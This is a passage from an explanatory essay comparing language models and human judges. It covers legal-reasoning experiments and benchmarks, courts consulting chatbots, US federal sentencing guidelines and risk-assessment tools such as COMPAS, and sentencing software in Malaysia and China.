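Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide it. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in another, so the court first had to choose which state's law applied. That choice could cap the damages.

In *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), each judge sat in an imaginary court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming follows a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota follows a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Here that pointed to the state where both parties lived.

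| Where the court sits | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Posner and Saran counted a decision as an error if it departed from the law the court was supposed to apply. By that measure, GPT-5 made no errors under either the rule or the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made none, though some other models did. Press accounts reported that GPT-5 was correct 100% of the time and the judges 52%.

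The judges did not choose at random, although their 52% accuracy was close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two states. Spamann and Klerman (2023) reported in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* that the judges leaned somewhat towards the injured plaintiff under both the rule and the standard. Judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard also tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule requires.

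The experiment balanced its cases so that each state's law is correct in two of the four cells of the table. A judge who always chose the law that gave the plaintiff full compensation would therefore score about 50%. So would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, which is right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. A score of about 50% doesn't show whether a judge was confused or consistently followed a different principle.

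Calling a decision "correct" also means less under the standard. A judge in Wyoming who applies the wrong state's law has broken a clear rule, but a judge in South Dakota who does so may only have weighed the connections differently. Posner and Saran accept that such departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness".

Sympathy had no detectable effect in this experiment. *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reported at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that the parties' likeability did. The claim that sympathy sways judges more than models therefore depends mostly on the 31 judges in the war crimes case. The evidence that models follow the stated law more closely than judges do is stronger, because it appears in both experiments.

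### Did the judges make mistakes or use good judgment?

The judges may simply have made mistakes. Choice of law is a technical subject, and Posner said in his lecture that some judges got the facts or the law wrong. The war crimes case looks worse for them. If an appeal fails partly because of the defendant's character, but the judges write only about precedent, the defendant cannot challenge the real reason.

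The other reading is that experienced judges rightly depart from rules when following them would lead to a bad outcome. A draft of Klerman and Spamann's study, *Law Matters* (2021), reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. Someone who thinks it harsh to leave an injured person partly uncompensated may consider that good judging. But a legislature that caps damages has usually heard this objection and rejected it, so Manning's worry about judges undoing legislative bargains applies here.

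Posner and Saran leaned towards the second reading in their 2025 paper, mainly because GPT-4o decided like the students. They argued that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse one. That doesn't follow, because students may be worse than judges at almost everything a judge does and still be better at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable. Experience can teach judges when a rule is unjust, but it can also make them too confident in their first impressions.

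A sitting judge's description of her work fits neither reading very well. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, discussed the experiment with Rapoport in a 2025 conversation in the *ABI Journal*, a magazine for bankruptcy lawyers. She said that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". But she may announce the decision orally instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote regretting the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers that they may not like the ruling and should settle. These steps all soften a bad result without departing from the law, and an experiment that records only the final decision misses them.

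Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by testing the same judges on cases where following the law would be plainly harsh and on cases where only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the defendant's manner. If the judges departed from the law only in the harsh cases, they would be showing the wisdom that Posner and Saran credit them with.

Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases where applying the rules strictly is desirable. That may be true of appeals, which tend to reach court because someone can argue about the law. It is less convincing for speeding fines and benefit payments, where people mostly want officials to apply the published rules to everyone.

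Models also differ from one another on legal questions, as they do on conflicting values. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five systems over 158,388 decisions. The systems advised a party, rather than ruling as a judge, on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time.

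### Criminal cases with two ways to fail

In the war crimes appeal, a model that ignored the defendant's character was doing what the law required. But at sentencing, the law usually requires judges to consider the defendant's circumstances. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries.

Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One is the court's recorded decision, an over-rigid one applies the matching statute to the facts whatever the circumstances, and an ungrounded one argues from the story on legal bases that the record doesn't support. The models receive the evidence, which can include audio and still images from recordings, along with candidate statutes and comparable precedents. They must name the charge, outcome and sentence, and give reasons.

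The researchers place a model's decision by finding which of the three judgments it comes closest to. A different type of outcome adds to the distance, and so does a different sentence, according to the formula:

sentence distance = |log(1 + a) − log(1 + b)|

The logarithms make proportions matter more than absolute differences. If a and b are in months, the distance between one year and two is |log 13 − log 25| ≈ 0.65, while the distance between ten years and eleven is |log 121 − log 133| ≈ 0.09. An extra year counts about seven times as much on a one-year sentence as on a ten-year sentence.

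Tu and colleagues tested the models on 128 of the cases. Converted from percentages into numbers of cases, the results were:

| Model | Nearest the recorded judgment | Nearest the over-rigid one | Nearest the ungrounded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
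| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

GPT-5.6 came closest to the recorded judgment in 93.75% of cases. The commercial models tended to err by being too rigid, which fits Posner and Saran's findings. The last three models in the table, which are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), tended to err by being too flexible.

The best models' leanings are based on very few cases, however. GPT-5.6 missed only eight, and Gemini's seven-to-five split could easily be chance. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference in direction to scale, but the companies don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, and DeepSeek's model is about ten times as large as the other two open models.

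The direction of a model's errors also depends on how engineers arrange the work. Tu and colleagues built a system in which separate copies of Qwen each established one element of the offence, such as whether the injury was serious, before another copy decided the case. This raised Qwen's share of decisions nearest the recorded judgment from 55% to 85%, and its remaining errors leaned slightly towards rigidity. Replacing the audio recordings with written descriptions lowered the system's average score by 24 percentage points. A model given only a transcript in court might therefore be much less accurate.

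These figures measure how closely models agree with courts, not how just their decisions are. If a court sentenced somebody too harshly, a model that chose a fairer term would score lower. A model can also come closest to the recorded judgments without always matching them. GPT-5.6 named the same charge as the court in 89% of cases and exactly the same sentence in 85%.

The sentence figure is surprisingly high. Judges often give different sentences for similar crimes, so even an excellent judge who knew only the evidence would be unlikely to guess a colleague's exact term that often. In some cases, the court may have had little choice. The researchers also used cases whose recordings were already public, and the models' training data may have included news reports of them. The researchers replaced the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, but an unusual crime is recognisable without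 names. Larger commercial models have probably memorised more such reports, which could explain part of their lead. A test on cases decided after the models' training ended would help settle this.

### Siding with the majority

The US Supreme Court's divided decisions provide harder legal questions, since the justices disagreed about the answers. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, built LePhilBench from such cases. It has 110 test cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The models read a summary of the facts and answered a yes-or-no question on which the two opinions disagreed. When the prompt didn't describe a particular judge, ten models sided with the Court about 91% of the time on average. Individual models ranged from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

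The models probably remembered many of the outcomes, since all the cases date from before July 2025 and lawyers and journalists write about Supreme Court decisions at great length. Their average agreement with the Court is higher than the justices' own average could be. When all nine sit and at least one dissents, at most eight of the nine, or 89%, can side with the Court, and in a five-to-four decision the share is 56%. The high agreement could also mean that the majority usually had the better legal argument and the models recognised it, but it would be odd if models that had read only a short summary found the majority's answer more compelling than the justices who heard the argument did.

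In another test, the researchers gave each model a profile of the justice whose answer it had to predict, without the justice's name. To build the profile, they had models read the justice's earlier opinions and rate them on fourteen questions of legal philosophy, such as natural law against legal positivism. Half the answers to predict came from dissents, so always siding with the Court would score 50%. With the profiles, the models averaged about 62%. They were correct for 83% of the justices who wrote for the Court but only 41% of the dissenters.

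Without the profiles, the models matched the dissent only 9% of the time, so the profiles did change their answers. But even with a profile of the dissenter's philosophy, the models more often predicted that the dissenter would agree with the majority. Hiding the justice's name doesn't stop a model from relying on memory, because it may still recognise the case and have memorised the ruling. In a new dispute, the model would have no memorised ruling to draw on, so a court that consulted it might see quite different behaviour.

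### Advocates and written judgments

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge is bad if they never change their mind or always agree with the best advocate. They used fifteen appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, to test where models fall between these extremes.

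Some models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, while others acted as judges. The facts stayed the same when a stronger advocate replaced a weaker one, so a change in the decision showed the effect of advocacy. This method doesn't require an agreed right answer, which hard cases lack. Suttle and Lillis found significant differences between models that heard one advocate and those that heard two on opposite sides. Tests in which a single speaker tries to persuade a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in court. It is unclear how much persuasion is too much, since good lawyers also sway human judges and are paid to do so.

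Judges must also write reasons that other lawyers can check, which JusticeAxis doesn't score. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam had fifty multiple-choice questions and a two-hour practical paper that required a written judgment. The models did well enough on the questions, but none passed the written paper. The faults in their judgments included invented material, wrong citations of the law and weak logic.

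All three models are now old, and one exam paper is a small test, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.6. The findings on grading may stay relevant for longer. The researchers also had language models grade the answers, and those grades often differed from the official committee's. The models that failed the real exam had done fairly well in the researchers' own trials on past papers. An agency that relies on software to check its software may be similarly misled.

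### The trampoline and the chatbot

Judges have begun to consult chatbots themselves, usually on narrower questions. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he had thought about it for "hours and hours (and hours)". Dictionaries didn't help. If landscaping had to be natural, it would exclude walkways and accent lights, and if it had to be decorative, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and regarded as landscaping.

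This back-garden dispute falls in what Hart called the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a word applies. Newsom put the question to chatbots and described the experiment in a separate opinion, although the answer did not affect the outcome. He suggested that models might help show what a word ordinarily means because they train on enormous amounts of everyday writing. Among the risks he listed were that models invent things and miss speech that never reaches the internet, and that litigants might try to manipulate them.

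If a chatbot is used as evidence of ordinary meaning, its answers should match those of ordinary people and shouldn't depend on how a judge phrases the question. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that changing the form of a question changed the models' interpretations, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgments. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested on invented rules tracked people's ratings much more closely, so reliability may vary a good deal with the model and the task. A judge who asks one chatbot one question can't easily tell which result applies.

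In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman examined Newsom's queries and found that the approach in *Snell* was brittle despite its apparent caution. They partly blame the chat window, which shows a single answer from a single model and hides how much the answers vary. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom collected many answers from several models and looked for a "common core". This is an improvement because it exposes random variation, but asking the same question repeatedly can't show whether a different wording would have produced a different core. For that, a judge would need to vary the wording too and publish all the results.

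Even a perfectly stable answer might not deserve much weight. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a legitimate interpretation of law takes more than plausible words, and that supporters of chatbots haven't explained what else it takes. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the claim that models can make judging more objective. A judge who consults a model still chooses which one to use, how to word the question and when to stop asking. Newsom's openness about his queries at least let other people test them.

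Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to chatbots mainly in hard cases, where judges feel least sure of themselves and the tools may be most likely to fail. *Snell* fits that pattern, though one case can't establish it. They cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then asked a model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, which made mistakes in the arguments easier to overlook.

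## What have algorithms done in criminal sentencing?

American courts were using formulas in sentencing long before judges could consult chatbots. Sentencing is a severe test for any formula because it combines several of the difficulties in Wu's list. The stakes are high, the person's circumstances matter, and the aims of punishment conflict. Federal law requires judges to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve four purposes, which it does not rank. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) lists them. They are to punish justly (retribution), discourage crime (deterrence), protect the public from the defendant (incapacitation) and help the defendant to reform (rehabilitation).

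Leah, 21, and Martin, 52, are imaginary bank robbers. On different days, each hands a teller a note demanding money, shows no weapon, leaves with a few thousand dollars and later pleads guilty. Each has already served fourteen months for stealing a car and thirty days for shoplifting. Leah grew up in violent homes, is addicted to opioids and owed money to a dealer who had threatened her. Martin had a steady job and wanted the money to buy a boat.

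Retribution suggests a shorter sentence for Leah, since most people would blame her less. Incapacitation may suggest a longer one, because people in their early twenties reoffend much more often than people in their fifties. Rehabilitation suggests drug treatment for Leah and perhaps nothing in particular for Martin. A judge who knows everything about them still has to decide how much each purpose should count.

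### An algorithm on paper

Since 1987, federal judges have worked out a recommended sentence from a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* describes this 258-box grid as the starting point for every federal sentence, and reports that courts sentenced 61,678 defendants under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024. Anyone with a pencil can do the arithmetic. For Leah and Martin it goes like this:

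- Robbery: 20 levels
- The money belonged to a bank: +2
- The defendant pleaded guilty and accepted responsibility: −3
- Offence level: 20 + 2 − 3 = 19

The fourteen-month sentence adds 3 criminal history points and the thirty-day sentence adds 1. Four points put both defendants in category III. The relevant part of the table, in months of imprisonment, is:

| Offence level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
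|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24–30 | 27–33 | 30–37 | 37–46 |
| 19 | 30–37 | 33–41 | **37–46** | 46–57 |
| 22 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 51–63 | 63–78 |

Leah and Martin both get a range of 37 to 46 months. If they had robbed a shop instead of a bank, they would be at level 17 and the minimum would be seven months lower. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), due to take effect on 1 November 2026, leave the table unchanged.

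The calculation leaves out everything that distinguishes Leah from Martin. Congress told the commission that education, job history and family ties were generally inappropriate reasons for recommending prison or a longer term, because it wanted to stop judges from imprisoning people for lacking jobs and stable families. The same instruction prevents Leah's upbringing from affecting her sentencing range. Her range also falls in a zone of the table where prison is the only recommended option, so a judge who preferred a treatment programme would have to go outside the guidelines.

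The arithmetic is simple, but choosing what to enter requires judgement. Suppose Leah had wrapped her hand in a towel to make the teller think she had a gun. Under a note in the manual, this counts as a dangerous weapon, which would add three levels and raise her range to 51–63 months. Hart would have recognised the problem, since a towel is well outside the core meaning of "weapon". The note is in the commission's commentary rather than the guidelines themselves, and American lawyers disagree about how much such notes should bind judges. On 13 October 2026, the Supreme Court heard *Beaird v. U.S.*, a case about whether courts must still defer to the commentary (Ghose, O'Connell and Eriksen, 2026, *What's At Stake As Justices Rethink Sentencing Commentary*).

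### Why the grid became advisory

For the grid's first eighteen years, judges had to sentence within its range unless they could justify one of a limited set of exceptions. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing crack cocaine with intent to sell it, on evidence that supported a maximum of 262 months under the guidelines. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings moved him to a cell with a minimum of 360 months, which was the sentence he received.

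The court held that this violated his right to a jury trial, because a judge had found the facts that raised the maximum, using a lower standard of proof. It made the guidelines advisory, so judges must still calculate the range but may sentence outside it. The court objected to a judge finding those facts rather than to the use of a table, so *Booker* does not support the argument that a formula is too crude for sentencing.

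Judges used to calculate the range, consider a list of official reasons for departing from it, and then consider the broader factors in the statute. After *Booker* the second step became largely redundant and judges increasingly skipped it, so the commission removed it in 2025. It deleted most departures, along with its policy statements on personal characteristics such as age. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* notes that two reductions survived, one for helping investigators and one for quick guilty pleas. The commission intended the change not to affect outcomes. A judge who thinks 37 months is too long for someone of Leah's age can still say so, but now relies directly on the statute.

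Judges can depart far from the sentencing grid. Tymkovich (2026), in *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals*, recounts that the defendant pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress and their families. His range was 33 to 41 months, but the prosecution, the defence and the probation office all asked for probation, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". Within days, Moon Seals had threatened a former federal official. Judges often have to take such risks, and one bad result does not show that the decision was foolish.

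### Judges who sentenced the same people

The best argument for a sentencing formula is that judges disagree a great deal without one. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave fifty federal judges files on the same twenty defendants and compared the sentences they proposed. For one bank robber, the proposed terms ranged from five to eighteen years. For a man convicted of extortion, they ranged from three years with no fine to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In sixteen of the twenty cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

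Kevin Clancy and colleagues (1981) found much the same in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. They gave 208 federal judges sixteen invented cases, and the judges unanimously chose prison in only three. The judges in both studies worked from paper and nobody went to prison as a result, so they may have taken less care than usual. But they all had the same facts, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the spread. The unranked purposes probably explain some of it, since a judge who cares most about deterrence and one who cares most about rehabilitation can each sentence consistently and still differ by years.

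Such findings helped persuade Congress to create the guidelines, which seem to have modestly reduced the differences between judges. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared judges whose courts assigned them cases more or less at random. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Afterwards the gap was about 11%, or 3.9 months. Crystal Yang (2014) found in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* that disparities between judges roughly doubled after *Booker*.

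Newer evidence of the same kind comes from outside criminal law. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained programs to predict French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Programs trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general program trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by many judges. On a common accuracy measure, the best single-judge program scored 92.85% and the general program 82.63%. This suggests that judges have stable personal habits. The evidence is weaker than that from the American experiments, because the judges heard different families' cases, and comparing the best of several single-judge programs with one general program exaggerates the gap.

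A formula can also apply an unjust rule to everyone. For about twenty years, the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine as equivalent to a hundred grams of powder cocaine. Most of the people sentenced for crack were black. Judges who followed the table would have given the same crack dealer similar sentences, which the commission itself later considered too harsh. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could depart from the range because they disagreed with the ratio. Judges could therefore use their discretion to correct a bad rule, although that discretion also increased disparity in sentencing.

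### How a risk score works

A risk assessment tool is also a sheet of points, but its points come from statistics on which characteristics tended to accompany later arrests or convictions. The grid's levels are a committee's view of how serious a crime is.

The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, has a published scoring sheet. This is the part that estimates whether a released defendant will be arrested again, filled in for Leah and Martin:

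| Question | Possible points | Leah | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Another charge pending at the time? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions? | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years? | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
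| Earlier sentence to jail or prison? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **13** | **6** | **4** |

A conversion table turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. Leah's 6 points become a score of 4, and Martin's 4 points become a score of 3. A local policy then attaches a recommendation to each score, such as release with regular check-ins. The scores differ only because Leah is 21, an age that makes her seem both less blameworthy and more dangerous.

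The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used risk assessment tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Almost all the tools were checklists that someone scored by adding up points. Simple tools lose surprisingly little accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a tool with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which has access to 136.

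Risk scores used in sentencing don't estimate how much punishment a defendant deserves. Few people would send home a seventy-year-old who killed his business partner for money, even if he was very unlikely to commit another crime, or lock up a teenager for a decade because he would probably steal another bicycle. The scores also don't estimate how prison would affect the defendant. To sentence for incapacitation or rehabilitation, a judge needs to know how much less crime the defendant would commit under one sentence than under another, but a score only ranks the defendant against others.

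### What *State v. Loomis* allows

Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the formula because it was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly used his sex.

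In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Any report containing a score must carry a warning that the formula is a trade secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority defendants as high risk too often, and that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing.

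Officially, judges may use COMPAS only as advice, and only on a fairly narrow question, but these limits are hard to enforce. A judge who has read "high risk" cannot easily work out what sentence would have seemed right without it, and the required warnings give no guidance on how far to discount the score. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can test that claim. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that courts have done little to restrict such tools. Better evidence of how scores affect judges comes from Virginia, which kept good records.

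### Virginia's experiment

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, using a risk tool to identify suitable people. The state's sentencing commission analysed 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which characteristics were associated with a new felony conviction within three years. The resulting scoresheet covered the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. The commission set the cutoff so that the 25% with the lowest scores would qualify for diversion.

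The tool went statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the guidelines would otherwise have called for jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points. If the total fell below the cutoff, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page that the judge received. The judge could ignore the recommendation. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also knew the result while they negotiated guilty pleas, so it could affect a sentence before the judge saw the cover page.

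Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tool's recommendations affected sentences by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only those below the cutoff are recommended for diversion, so a sudden jump in sentences there is probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended.

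This comparison can't show whether Virginia was better off with the tool, because judges might have been harsher to everyone above the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac therefore also measured how sentences for eligible defendants changed after the tool arrived, and subtracted the change for defendants it did not cover. Anything else that altered sentencing across the state, such as a change in public mood, should affect both groups and cancel out.

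The net effect on imprisonment was close to zero because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that crime fell, although imprisoning higher-risk people in place of lower-risk ones should have reduced it. Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 published version likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

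Age explains part of this. Young defendants had much higher scores, but judges often spared them prison. Judges have traditionally done this because they regard the young as less to blame. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. A simulation suggests these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

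Whether judges were making a mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence. They should have imprisoned more people like Leah if the only aim was to prevent as much crime as possible with a fixed number of prison beds, but they had good reason not to if the aim was also to punish people according to blame. Many judges in Virginia may have assessed the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more, whereas earlier research had tended to treat the release of a high-risk defendant as a sign that the judge had misjudged the risk.

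Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations. Prison might have made high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would cancel the benefit of holding them, but they found that imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The tool might also have been a poor predictor. This explanation has more support, because even the best model they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Such a model can still sort people into groups with higher and lower average risk, but it is little help in predicting what any particular person will do.

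The researchers found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. The gaps did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Even if a tool makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score, it can contribute to unequal sentences, depending on when judges overrule it.

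The commission designed Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders to allow harsher sentences. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged. People with higher scores did get longer sentences, but on balance sentences for rape fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made leniency politically safer, because a judge could share the blame if the offender committed another crime. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends does far more damage to a judge's career than imprisoning someone who would not have.

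Virginia's main tool was simple and more than twenty years old, and the state dropped employment and marital status from it in 2013. A more accurate tool might have done more good, but it would not have settled whether youth should shorten a sentence. Disagreement over that question was one reason the existing tool had limited effect.

### The sentencing tool in Sabah and Sarawak

Courts in Malaysia have let software propose the length of a sentence, whereas risk scores give the judge a prediction and leave the judge to decide the length. The judiciary developed the system with Sarawak Information Systems, and a court in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice*. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the system covered only drug possession and rape at its launch.

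The software compares the case with decisions from 2014 to 2019 in the courts' database and recommends a sentence. Chee (2020), in *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance*, stresses that the software does not pass sentence. The magistrate read its recommendations and then sentenced the defendants. Officials describe the tool as a guide that should not replace human judgement.

The main argument for the software was consistency, which had also been the argument for the American sentencing grid. Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020) said that inconsistent sentences would "no longer be an issue". Software that recommends sentences close to past ones would probably narrow the spread if judges followed it, but it would also preserve any tendencies the judges of 2014 to 2019 shared, including any harshness. The Khazanah Research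 Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges had followed the recommendation in only about a third of the cases it examined. Some gave lower sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave higher ones because they wanted a stronger deterrent. An average of earlier sentences cannot resolve these differences about the purposes of punishment.

The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) quotes defence lawyer Hamid Ismail, whose client was sentenced with the tool's help during a nationwide pilot. He was uneasy that courts were using the technology before lawyers, judges and the public understood it. A lawyer can challenge a precedent by showing that the earlier case was different, but to challenge a recommendation, the lawyer would need to know which past cases produced it and how much each one counted.

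### China's assistance systems

China's sentencing guidance already resembles a program. The judge picks a starting term for the offence, then adjusts it by percentages. For example, the judge can usually take up to 40% off if the offender surrendered voluntarily to the police. Software that assists judges, such as a system in Hainan province, extracts the relevant facts from the case file, suggests a term and shows the judge similar cases. Some courts also use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and alerts senior judges if the sentence is unusual.

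In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI must not replace judges in making decisions, that its output is for reference only, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. But the South China Morning Post (2022), in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reported that judges had to consult the AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. This gives a busy judge a reason to agree even when the recommendation looks slightly wrong, because only disagreeing requires a written explanation.

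Requiring judges to give reasons can make sense. Virginia's judges must also explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of their sentences stay within them. Those guidelines give a published range, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind it. Judges have a harder time giving reasons against a recommendation when the system doesn't show how it was reached.

### Language models that propose sentences

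Language models have proposed many criminal sentences in experiments, but the cases were closed or invented, so the models neither advised a court nor decided anything. In JusticeAxis, the best model usually proposed exactly the sentence the court had imposed, perhaps partly because it had memorized the cases. The Malaysian tool also tries to match past sentences, so it has the same weakness.

Other researchers have looked for bias by changing one detail of a case at a time. If only the defendant's sex changes, for instance, the proposed sentence should normally stay the same. In *LLMs on Trial*, Yiran Hu and colleagues (2025) compiled 177,100 versions of Chinese case facts and tested sixteen models. They found widespread inconsistency and bias, especially for demographic details, and neither newer nor larger models were detectably fairer. Developers have released many models since, so these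 results may be out of date, but a court could still use the method to test any system before relying on it. It could not test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first version of the case.

AI has also been used in sentencing to produce something close to testimony. At a hearing in Arizona in 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who had been shot dead, played a video in which an AI likeness of him spoke of forgiveness, based on what his sister imagined he would say. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and felt that it was genuine, and he sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona manslaughter sentencing vacated due to use of AI 'victim impact statement'* reports that an appeals court threw out the sentence on 30 September 2026 but left the conviction in place. The court held that the video "erases the interpretive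 distance" between what the family believed and what the victim himself would have said. If the sister had read out the same words as her own guess, the judge would have known whose opinion he was hearing.

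## Should a person make the gravest decisions even if software is more accurate?

Many complaints about sentencing software concern fixable faults. The makers of COMPAS could publish its formula, and Virginia could look for a tool that predicts reoffending better. But Wu objects to a fully automated death sentence even if the machine is more reliable than a jury at telling the guilty from the innocent.

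The claim that a person should make the gravest decisions even if software is more accurate is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that people should make them because software still makes too many mistakes. The weaker claim no longer holds once the software is good enough. The stronger claim has to rest on something a person contributes besides getting the decision right. Solove and Matsumi (2024) come close to making both claims in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, where they write that judging people raises emotional and moral questions that algorithms cannot handle yet and may never be able to handle. The conclusion that people should keep making grave decisions is popular, and The Nation (2026) reported that even people who promote AI for American courts say it should never fully replace human judges.

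Wu's example also combines the question of whether a man committed a murder with the question of whether he should die for it. The first is a question of fact, which has an answer even if nobody can find it, while the second is a moral question. A machine's reliability on the factual question is little evidence of its reliability on the moral one. In American capital trials, jurors usually decide guilt first and hear separate evidence about punishment only if they convict.

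### Being heard

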